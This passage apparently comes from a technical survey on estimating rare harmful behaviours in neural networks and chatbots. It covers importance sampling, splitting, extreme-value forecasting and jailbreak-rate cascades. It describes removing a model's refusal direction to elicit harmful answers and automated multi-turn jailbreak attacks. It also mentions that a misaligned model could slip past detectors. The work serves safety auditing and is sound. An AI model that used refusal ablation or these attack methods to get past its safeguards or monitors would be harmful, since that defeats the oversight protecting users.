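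Wu and Hilton choose D′ in two ways, both using gradients. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent. It multiplies the original probability of each token at each position by exp(s/T), then rescales the results to add up to one. The score s estimates how much putting that token in that position would raise the target's logit, averaged over inputs from D′. The number T controls how far D′ departs from D. Because the scores and D′ depend on each other, ITGIS has to refine them together.

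ITGIS cannot represent combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token is any better than another, and adjusting them separately achieves little. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input. Its D′ is proportional to D(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of inputs:

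1. Pick a position in the current input at random.
2. Use the gradient to find replacement tokens likely to raise the target's logit, and choose one of them at random.
3. Accept or reject the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input, in the long run, as often as D′ requires.

The proposal step comes from an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. Both methods in effect attack the network and record how unlikely each successful attack was, and neither can give a positive estimate unless at least one attack succeeds.

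### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton's other two methods don't need an input that produces the target output. They run the network on ordinary samples from D, fit a simple distribution to the numbers it computes, and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region where the network would produce the target output. Wu and Hilton call this approach "non-constructive" in their slides.

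Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two. On each run, it records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability of a gap of zero or less. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations below the average, and the probability is about 2.9 in 10 million. With a standard deviation of 1.8, it is about 1.4 in 100 million, roughly a twentieth as large. A small error in the fitted standard deviation can therefore change the estimate greatly, and real gaps needn't follow a normal distribution so far from the average.

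Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It works with the activations just before the network computes its final scores, which in these networks are 512 numbers per input. The steps are as follows:

1. Collect these activations from n ordinary runs.
2. Transform them so that all directions have the same spread and no two are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector in the transformed space that would make the network output the target.
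4. Split each activation into a part a along that direction and a part b containing everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of combinations for which the target wins.

With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of runs used to compute the true values. QLD can count the combinations in which the target wins without checking each one. It sorts the a parts, works out for each b which values of a would make the target win, and looks up how many of the a parts have those values.

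The weak point is the recombination, which treats a and b as independent although whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose a is large enough in one run in 1,000 and b is favourable in one run in 1,000. If they are independent, the probability of both is one in a million. Otherwise it could be anywhere from zero, if the two never occur together, to one in 1,000, if they always do.

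This kind of assumption can make an estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. In his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) uses it to estimate the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. He starts with grids whose boxes are all correct and treats the row and column conditions as independent. This gives an estimate of 15,218 grids, but there are about 7 × 10²¹.

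### The first ranking and the objection to it

In Wu and Hilton's results, both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD barely beat their stand-in for plain sampling, which gave every token the same well-chosen estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller networks and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger networks. The results also varied a good deal between input distributions.

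This was awkward for the Alignment Research Center, which had hoped to show the value of looking at activations. David Matolcsi, who worked there for a little over a year and contributed to the theory, likes the experiment but considers it a negative result for the centre's own methods. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) explains why he became sceptical of its programme. The rival methods could also have been stronger. According to the centre's post, the team left out more advanced forms of importance sampling because it was more interested in activations.

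The argument for continuing to work on methods that use activations depends on situations the experiment didn't include. Importance sampling fails when it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces the target output, as with a chosen output of SHA-256. All 6,144 targets had already appeared in the 4.3 billion runs, so inputs that produce them existed, and the test was bound to favour methods that search for such inputs.

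Wu's post also describes a possible use in training. In ordinary adversarial training, a developer finds inputs that cause a harmful output and trains the network on them. An estimate based on activations might give the developer a quantity to reduce even when no such input is known. Hilton was still arguing for white-box methods in his 2025 talk. These are reasonable grounds for more research, but not evidence that QLD's estimates are accurate where no example can be found.

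Matolcsi doubts that any such method will cope with realistic behaviour. He asks how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random English words, to write at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. He can't see how anyone would estimate the total probability of the many unlikely routes to that ending. He also worries about correlations in the inputs. Suppose a network misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each of these traits appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the traits were independent, the probability of all three together would be 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, and studying the network alone wouldn't reveal how often.

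Matolcsi reports that the centre usually answers that an estimate only has to be as good as what the network itself "knows" about such correlations. He says that after a year there he still can't explain what this means. The problem doesn't arise in the experiment, because the input tokens are independent by construction.

### Scoring an estimate

Any ranking of these methods depends on how one measures error. Squared error is useless here because a method that always returned zero would score very well. If p is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while an estimate of ten times p has a squared error of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹.

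Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. If p is the true probability and e the estimate, the loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

(The centre's post inverts the ratio, apparently by mistake.) The loss is zero when e equals p, and it depends only on the ratio between them, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. It is also a proper scoring rule: someone unsure of p gets the best expected score by reporting their average estimate of p.

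Suppose p is one in a million. A tenfold underestimate, one in 10 million, makes the ratio of p to the estimate 10 and the loss 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. A tenfold overestimate, one in 100,000, makes the ratio 0.1 and the loss 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. The loss is nearly five times as large for the underestimate. The imbalance grows with the error, so that a thousandfold underestimate gives a loss of about 992 and a thousandfold overestimate about 5.9.

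An estimate of zero makes the ratio and the loss infinite, and importance sampling gives exactly zero whenever it finds no successful input. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by transforming each estimate e into aeᶜ + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method, network and distribution, leaving out the token being scored. An estimate of zero then became b, a small number.

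In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody could do this in practice, because choosing the constants requires knowing the true probabilities of other rare tokens. A developer might fit the constants on more common outputs, whose probabilities plain sampling can measure, but would then be assuming that the same correction holds for rare ones.

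Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, needs no such transformation. For one estimate it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (p − t)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from e to p.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every point between the estimate and the true value, with more weight on smaller probabilities. The number α sets how much more. The tiny constant ε keeps the weight finite at zero, and the factor in front makes errors at different values of p comparable. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss exactly, and setting it to 0 gives squared error apart from the scale. The formula then yields these losses for a tenfold error, whatever the value of p:

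| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 |

A value of 1.5 penalises the two errors equally. Parulekar and Liu suggest that value for a neutral comparison of methods, about 2 for overseeing ordinary products, and between 3 and 6 for an audit of catastrophic risk, where missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm. They also allow a separate, additional penalty for errors about the rarest events.

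With α at 1.5 and the chosen ε, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million token has a finite loss of about 1,065, which is about 360 times the loss for a tenfold error. The exact penalty is partly a convention, since a larger ε would make it smaller.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting approaches rare inputs through a series of easier conditions, whereas importance sampling has to find them in one search. Suppose an event happens when a case passes six stages in a row, and one in ten of the cases that reach each stage passes it. The probability of the event is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but each stage's pass rate is high enough to estimate from an ordinary sample.

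For a network, the stages can be thresholds on a score, such as the target's logit minus the highest rival logit. The analyst draws 1,000 inputs and sets the first threshold so that the best 100 pass. She discards the rest and copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again. To avoid having only copies of the same 100 inputs, she makes a series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would take it below the threshold. The changes follow rules that keep the population typical of inputs from D that pass the threshold. She then sets the next threshold so that the best tenth of the new population pass, and repeats the procedure until the target has the highest logit. In the ideal case, six stages with 1,000 inputs each give a relative error of about 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that, although the random changes also require runs.

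Webb and colleagues had used splitting on image-recognition networks, where one can change a pixel slightly. Text cannot be changed so gradually, because replacing a single token may alter the score abruptly. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply the method to the same final activations that QLD uses, calling the result Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It tracks 2,000 activations and keeps the best 40 per cent at each stage, so it needs about 15 stages to reach a probability of one in a million. Between stages, each activation takes 900 small steps, each combining a random move with a pull towards typical values.

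GA-AMLS needs a distribution that describes typical activations, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. They use a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but gives more probability to extreme values, and fit its centre and spread to the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs. The method then estimates the target's probability under this prior, not under D. If the prior has the wrong shape far from the average, the estimate will be wrong however long the method runs. Some of the activations the method samples may not correspond to any possible input.

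The choice of prior strongly affected the estimates on hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu tried several priors on 12 tokens with the two-layer network and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The proportion was 92 per cent with a normal distribution, 50 per cent with a Student-t distribution that had slightly heavier tails, 8 per cent with the version they adopted, and zero with one that had even heavier tails. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions. An auditor who didn't know the true answers would have no obvious way to tell whether it mattered for her inputs.

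### The best method depends on which error costs more

Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They also reran the older methods, after correcting a bug in the published QLD code that had made QLD look worse than it was. The table shows the average losses over the eight input distributions.

| Network | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
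| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The importance-sampling methods, which came first in the original experiment, are now last. They often found no successful input for the rarest tokens, and their estimates of zero are no longer replaced. Wu and Hilton's ranking seems to show which method's output is most informative to someone who already knows the true probabilities for similar tokens, while Parulekar and Liu's seems to show which output is best taken at face value. Auditors will usually have to take the output at face value.

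Whether GA-AMLS or QLD does better depends on α. When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, GA-AMLS is clearly better on the one-layer and four-layer networks. The two methods roughly tie on the two-layer network because the GA-AMLS prior fits the hexadecimal inputs badly. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS has an average loss of about 19 with that network, against 52 for QLD. When underestimates are penalised more, QLD does better on all three networks. Its recombined activations tend to make the target too likely, especially for the rarest tokens, but overestimates are penalised only lightly at α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are sometimes far too low, and a few severe underestimates are enough to give it a poor score.

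An auditor looking for signs of a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer QLD, while one who has to investigate every alarm might prefer GA-AMLS. Although QLD tends to overestimate, its estimates can still be far too low. At α = 2, its average loss on hexadecimal inputs with the two-layer network was about 14,600, and no overestimate in this range of probabilities can have a loss above about 20. At least one of its estimates must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

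Even the winning scores are poor in absolute terms. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS's loss of 17 on the one-layer network is what a method would get if every estimate were about 110 times too high or too low. QLD's loss of 67 corresponds to a factor of nearly 1,300. A few very bad estimates raise these averages, so most estimates are closer than these factors suggest, but a user can't tell which ones.

Repeating the calculation doesn't help. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 cases, and the five answers nearly always agreed closely. The errors varied much more from token to token, with a standard deviation ranging from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000, depending on the method and setting. An auditor could easily mistake the agreement between runs for accuracy.

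Since the true values for the rarest tokens are uncertain, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison at different levels of rarity. GA-AMLS had its largest advantage on the rarest tokens. It also did better on all three networks for tokens that occurred between 50 and 200 times in the 4.3 billion runs, where the true values are reliable to within about 14 per cent. For tokens more common than about one in 2 million, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer networks.

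GA-AMLS also took three to seven times as long per token as the importance-sampling methods and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. On the two-layer network it used more than a hundred times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS, enough for roughly 8 million ordinary runs. In 8 million runs, a one-in-a-million token would appear about eight times, and plain counting would give its probability to within about 35 per cent. Counting with the same amount of arithmetic might therefore well have beaten GA-AMLS on the more common targets in the benchmark, though it would almost always have given zero for a one-in-a-billion token.

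That comparison should favour GA-AMLS more as networks grow, because GA-AMLS repeats only the last step of the computation, which is a much smaller part of the work in a large network. It is unknown whether its prior would still fit. Parulekar and Liu tested networks of at most four layers, and researchers estimating rare events in full-size language models have mostly used other methods.

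## Do rare-event estimates work on full-size language models?

The tests on small networks involved estimating how often a particular token would come first. With a chatbot, the target behaviour is usually something like giving useful help with a crime. Too many different answers could do that for anyone to list them all, so a second language model usually has to detect the behaviour. Each run also takes far more computation, because the network writes a whole answer instead of one token. Wu and Hilton could check their methods against billions of runs, but researchers working with chatbots can usually do only 10,000 to 100,000 per prompt. Several methods do fairly well on behaviours common enough to appear in that many runs, but nobody has checked them on anything much rarer in a model of useful size.

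### Rare prompts and rare answers

A prompt's elicitation probability, q, is the chance that one answer to it shows the target behaviour. The overall probability, p, is the average of q over the input distribution. Finding the few prompts with a high q requires different methods from measuring a low q on a single prompt. Drawing thousands of answers to one prompt gives a good estimate of its q, but does not measure q for any other prompt.

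Testing only one answer per prompt can miss harmful behaviour that appears when a model is sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 per cent of them. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature one, it complied at least once with 74 per cent. The figures for Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. Some of this increase may be due to errors by the detector used to identify harmful answers. A detector that wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in 63 per cent of batches of 10,000 harmless answers.

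### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They leave the prompt alone and change the model that answers it:

1. Run the model on harmful and on harmless requests, and take the difference between the average activations. This gives a direction associated with refusing.
2. Remove part of that direction from the activations while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
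3. Draw answers from this steered model and let the detector mark the harmful ones.
4. Weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, and average over all the answers.

Long answers make the last step difficult because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 per cent higher than the steered model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A handful of such answers could dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore switch from the steered model to the original after the first few tokens, so that every later ratio is exactly one. They also blend the two models' token probabilities, and choose the settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

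Estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. It also did at least as well as counting on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), though they tested only 20 prompts for each.

The comparison leaves out every request that produced no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers, so it can't check probabilities much below one in 10,000. Even for a probability of one in 1,000, the 95 per cent interval for the count runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The paper also gives some far smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4. Estimates that small deserve little trust, because a thousand answers could easily miss a more common way for the behaviour to occur.

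These probabilities also depend heavily on how a request is worded. When xAI's Grok 3 reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, with no attempt to make them more effective, the estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45 per cent with the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

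### Extrapolating from a blend of two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but they don't use the weights. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the refusal direction removed, taking a share α from the original and 1 − α from the copy at every token. The blend usually complies when α is near zero and almost never does when it is near one. Once the compliance rate is below 50 per cent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They therefore measure the rate at several values of α, fit a line to its logarithm and extrapolate to α = 1, the original model.

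The method depends on the line staying straight over a range where nobody has seen a failure. It can also magnify small measurement errors, and measuring at more values of α reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the measured rate is 10 per cent at α = 0.6 and 1 per cent at α = 0.7. A line through these two points reaches one in 100,000 at α = 1. But if the 1 per cent rate came from 100 answers, it represents a single compliant answer. There might easily have been two, and the line would then reach 16 in 100,000. Doubling that one measurement multiplies the estimate by 16 because α = 1 is four times as far from the first point as the second point is.

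Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on harmful requests with which the model had never complied in 100 answers. They tried to predict which of these requests would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Their method did this as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. They scored predictions by the chance that a request that got a compliant answer had a higher estimate than one that didn't. This score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. They give no average error for the probabilities themselves.

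They also report that their method beat importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling sampled directly from the altered copy, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues found made a large difference, so the comparison may overstate their method's advantage.

### Tilting the distribution of answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a technique from statistical physics that needs no second model. They choose a measurable property of an answer, φ, and "tilt" the model's distribution by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(−λφ) and rescaling. A negative λ favours answers with a high φ.

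To sample from the tilted distribution, they take a random walk through answers, whereas MHIS walks through inputs. At each step, they cut the current answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending. If λ is −1, they always accept an ending that raises φ, and they accept one that lowers it by 2 with probability e⁻² (about 14 per cent). They do this at ten strengths of tilt in each direction. They then combine all these samples with some ordinary ones, using a standard reweighting method, to estimate the original distribution.

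The researchers tried this on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. For reading difficulty, one of the properties they studied, they compared the tilted samples with about 4 million ordinary continuations of a single story opening, using a similar number of tokens for each. The tilted samples covered extremes of difficulty that the ordinary ones never reached. Many of the hardest texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times. When the researchers doubled the length of the runs to check the estimates, most changed little, but some of the most extreme changed by nearly their whole value, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

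The model is tiny, but computation may not be the main obstacle to using a larger one. Dorman and colleagues calculate that the same analysis of Google's Gemini would take about one second of Google's total token processing. It is harder to meet the method's need for a property that changes gradually. Reading difficulty does, but a yes-or-no detector of compliance would give most refusals the same score, so the scores could not guide the sampler towards compliance. The researchers acknowledge that a behaviour like this would need a smoother proxy, and the estimate is then efficient only if the proxy tracks the behaviour well.

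### From a thousand prompts to a million

A developer also has to allow for prompts that it hasn't tested. Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel. They argue that this choice is plausible, but their method doesn't test it in each case.

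The method estimates q for each of a few hundred prompts and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln q). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extends the line to rarer scores. A straight line here means that if the riskiest of n prompts has q = 10⁻ᴸ, L shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The tenth riskiest, which represents one prompt in 100, has q = 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest has q = 10⁻⁶. For simplicity, this example fits the line through those two points only. L falls from 8 to 6, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast for L is then 4.5 at 10,000 prompts, about 3.4 at 100,000 and about 2.5 at a million. A behaviour that the tester would almost certainly never see in the 1,000-prompt test therefore has a forecast probability of 0.3 per cent on the riskiest prompt in a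 million.

The table shows what happens if the factor is slightly different, starting from the same riskiest prompt.

| Factor per tenfold increase | q for the riskiest prompt in a million | Share of prompts with q above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.9% | 1 in 110 million |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 1 in 110 billion |

Changing the slope by 0.05 either way moves the first forecast by a factor of about three. The second changes by a factor of 16 in one direction and 63 in the other, because the line must be extended much further to reach 10 per cent. An error of this size is ordinary. Even if the tail has exactly the assumed shape, ten points determine its slope only to within about a third, and the slopes in all three rows lie within that range.

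Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, with prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the tests, q was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They could calculate this exactly from the model's scores, without sampling, which made it practical to use 100,000 prompts per substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. On average the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, if both figures cover the same forecasts.

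Fitting a normal curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were off by a factor of about 250 on average. The gap between the two methods was much wider for forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given q, where the line was off by a factor of about 6 and the normal curve by about 4,500. The reason is the same one that makes the last column of the table change so much.

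The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harmful help, because the model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest prompt fell to a factor of about 1.5. The task was easier, though, because the highest probabilities were often large, and a forecast can't be far too high when the true value is already close to one. The result is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether any prompt will work reliably. The method predicted 75 per cent of the cases in which no prompt in the small sample succeeded more than half the time but one in the larger set did.

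The forecasts were also close when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

In all these tests, the small and large samples came from the same population, and the large one was at most about a thousand times bigger. Forecasting for a billion prompts from a sample of 1,000 would mean extending the line twice as far on the logarithmic scale.

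The methods for single prompts could give better values of q for this kind of forecast. Angell and colleagues made a start by using 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the prompts in the second group closely resembled prompts in the first.

### Cascades for jailbreaks and runaway answers

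*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to jailbreaks. Dorman and colleagues found that this method needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. Wang and colleagues get one from the detector, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the detector's activations, and use a "ruler" to score how close it is to the embeddings of known jailbreaks. The best ruler measured position along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. The method raises the threshold on this score in stages and multiplies the pass rates from each stage. Some answers above the last threshold aren't jailbreaks, and some jailbreaks fall below it, so the method uses labelled examples to correct the result.

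The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and another model attacked it over 20 turns, revising its attempt after each reply. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 per cent on average, by far the smallest error that any of these papers reports. This error means less than it seems to, because the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28 per cent and, more importantly, the jailbreaks weren't rare. Between 5 and 25 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the researchers made jailbreaks rare by assuming that only one user in 1,000 is hostile and dividing the success rate by 1,000. Counting successful attacks would have been enough to estimate the success rate, and the experiment didn't test whether one user in 1,000 is the right figure.

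The correction also depends on the kind of attack. When the researchers switched to attacks of a different style, the old correction gave an error of about 42 per cent. Fitting a new one reduced the error to 2.9 per cent but required labelled examples of the new attack, which an auditor won't have for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

Wang and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how the sampling behaves at each stage, that the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95 per cent confidence. This protects against false alarms, but a safety auditor would normally want a guarantee that the estimate isn't far too low, which the theorem doesn't provide.

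Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting without any access to the target's internals. Their method, RARETRAP, works on the prompt:

1. Draw a short list of random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Convert it into a prompt by a fixed rule, which uses the token embeddings of a separate open model, the surrogate.
3. Send the prompt to the target model and measure how severe the behaviour is in its answer.
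4. Keep the most severe cases, vary their random numbers slightly, and repeat with a higher threshold.

The behaviours are extremely long answers and endless repetition, which waste computing power. Both have a natural scale, so the researchers didn't need to devise a gradual score. They tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long answers only. They report estimates from as few as 200 queries. This saves queries only when the behaviour is rare, because 200 ordinary queries would probably reveal any behaviour with a probability above 1.5 per cent.

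The input distribution here is defined precisely enough for anyone to reproduce, unlike those in most safety tests. But the rule picks tokens by their position in the surrogate's embedding space, regardless of grammar or meaning, so the prompts are unlikely to resemble what people type. Changing the surrogate also changes the distribution, and therefore the probability. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

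### How far each method has been checked

| Method | Access needed | Quantity estimated | Rarest event checked by direct sampling | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered importance sampling | Weights | Harmful answers to one prompt | About 1 answer in 10,000 | Close to direct counts with 10–20 times fewer answers |
| Blending two models | Logits of the model and a less safe copy | Harmful answers to one prompt | 1 answer in 100,000 | None for the probability; ranks prompts as well as counting with up to 30 times fewer answers |
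| Tilted sampling | Answers, and the ability to rewrite their endings | Extreme values of a score for one prompt | About 1 answer in 4 million (tiny model) | Some extreme estimates changed by nearly 100% in longer runs |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Riskiest of n prompts | 1 prompt in 90,000 | Factor of 50 for a fixed sentence, 1.5 for sampled answers |
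| SCARCE | Detector's activations and labelled answers | Jailbreaks per turn across all users | 5–25% of attacks, scaled down by assumption | 2.6%, with references uncertain by 28% |
| RARETRAP | Prompts and answers only | Prompts that cause very long or repetitive answers | — | — |

An outside auditor without the weights can use only some of these methods. A developer can use more of them, and would probably do best to combine a method for single prompts with a forecast across prompts. The result would then contain the errors of both. If the estimates of q are too low for the riskiest prompts, the fitted line will be wrong even before it is extrapolated.

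Rare-event estimates will be harder to make for longer tasks. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. They give formulas for extending their method to reasoning and to conversations, but the weight then includes a ratio for every token in the exchange, and an agent that works for hours may write hundreds of thousands of tokens. For conversations, the tester also needs a realistic simulation of the user.

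### When the detector is wrong

In most of these experiments, the same detector labels the answers used for the estimate and those used for the "true" value. Its mistakes affect both in the same way, so the two values can agree closely and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues, for example, count an answer as a jailbreak if Llama Guard gives it a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. Their 2.6 per cent error is therefore an error in predicting Llama Guard's labels. The keyword test that Jones and colleagues used can also mislabel answers, since an answer could mention the keyword in a warning without giving any useful instructions.

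Researchers can also apply the correction in Wang and colleagues' method to a detector if people have checked some of its classifications. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the detector flags. The true rate is the flagged rate multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If a detector flags 2 answers in 10,000, with a precision of 60 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, the true rate is 2.4 in 10,000.

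A detector's precision can be used to estimate the rate of harmful answers only if it was measured on the same population. For example, a detector that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones has a precision of 99 per cent on a test set where half the answers are harmful, but only 0.9 per cent where one answer in 10,000 is. A tester who used the 99 per cent figure in the second case would overestimate the true rate by a factor of about 110.

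Recall is harder to measure than precision. In the same example, only about one unflagged answer in 100,000 is harmful, so a person would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one. Testers therefore usually measure recall on examples already known to be harmful, and hope that the detector does equally well on the rest. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. The detector would then catch a smaller share of that model's harmful answers than of the known examples, and the measured recall would be too high.

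## Can the probability be calculated from the weights without running the network?

All the methods described so far run the network and learn from the results. Even Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which needs no example of the target behaviour, starts with the activations from 65,536 ordinary runs. In principle, an analyst could estimate the probability without running the network, because the weights determine exactly what each layer does to its inputs. Given a mathematical description of the input distribution, the analyst could deduce the distribution of the first layer's activations, then the second layer's, and so on up to the output. An algorithm that deduces a network's average behaviour from its structure, rather than generalising from sampled runs, is called a mechanistic estimator, though the term has no formal definition yet.

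An exact description of the activations would become too complicated to use after a few layers. Practical methods therefore pass a summary from layer to layer, such as the mean of each activation, and make a default assumption about everything the summary leaves out. This works very well on some untrained networks, even for probabilities far too small to measure with the same amount of sampling, but much less well on deep networks.

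### From one layer to the next

The simplest networks to analyse are multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer receives every number from the layer before. A unit multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The on–off units described earlier use this function.

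The sum is easy to handle, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, no matter how the quantities are related. ReLU is harder, because two sums with the same mean can have different means after it. For example, a sum that is always zero still has a mean of zero after ReLU, but a sum that is equally likely to be 1 or −1 has a mean of one half. To find the next layer's means, an analyst therefore has to know how much each sum varies, and this depends on whether the numbers that go into the sum tend to rise and fall together.

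The crudest method, mean propagation, tracks the mean of each unit, with at most a rough figure for the spread, and treats the units as unrelated. Covariance propagation also tracks the covariance of every pair of units, which measures how far they vary together. It treats the sums as jointly normal and handles each layer as follows:

1. Multiply the list of means μ by the table of weights W to get Wμ, and turn the table of covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ. Both results are exact if μ and Σ were.
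2. Treat each sum as normal and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU. If the sum has mean m and standard deviation s, the new mean is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.
3. For each pair of units, multiply the covariance of their sums by the probability that the first sum is positive and by the probability that the second is. This is an approximation.
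4. Use the new means and covariances as the starting point for the next layer.

Cumulant propagation adds more detail. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with the mean (first order) and the variance or covariance (second order). The third-order cumulant of three quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. For a single quantity, it measures how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how the activations depart from one. The analyst chooses a highest order, K, and treats the higher cumulants as zero.

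Each extra order takes much more computation. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, 65,536 covariances, about 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many of these are duplicates because listing the same units in a different sequence gives the same value.

### The presumption of independence

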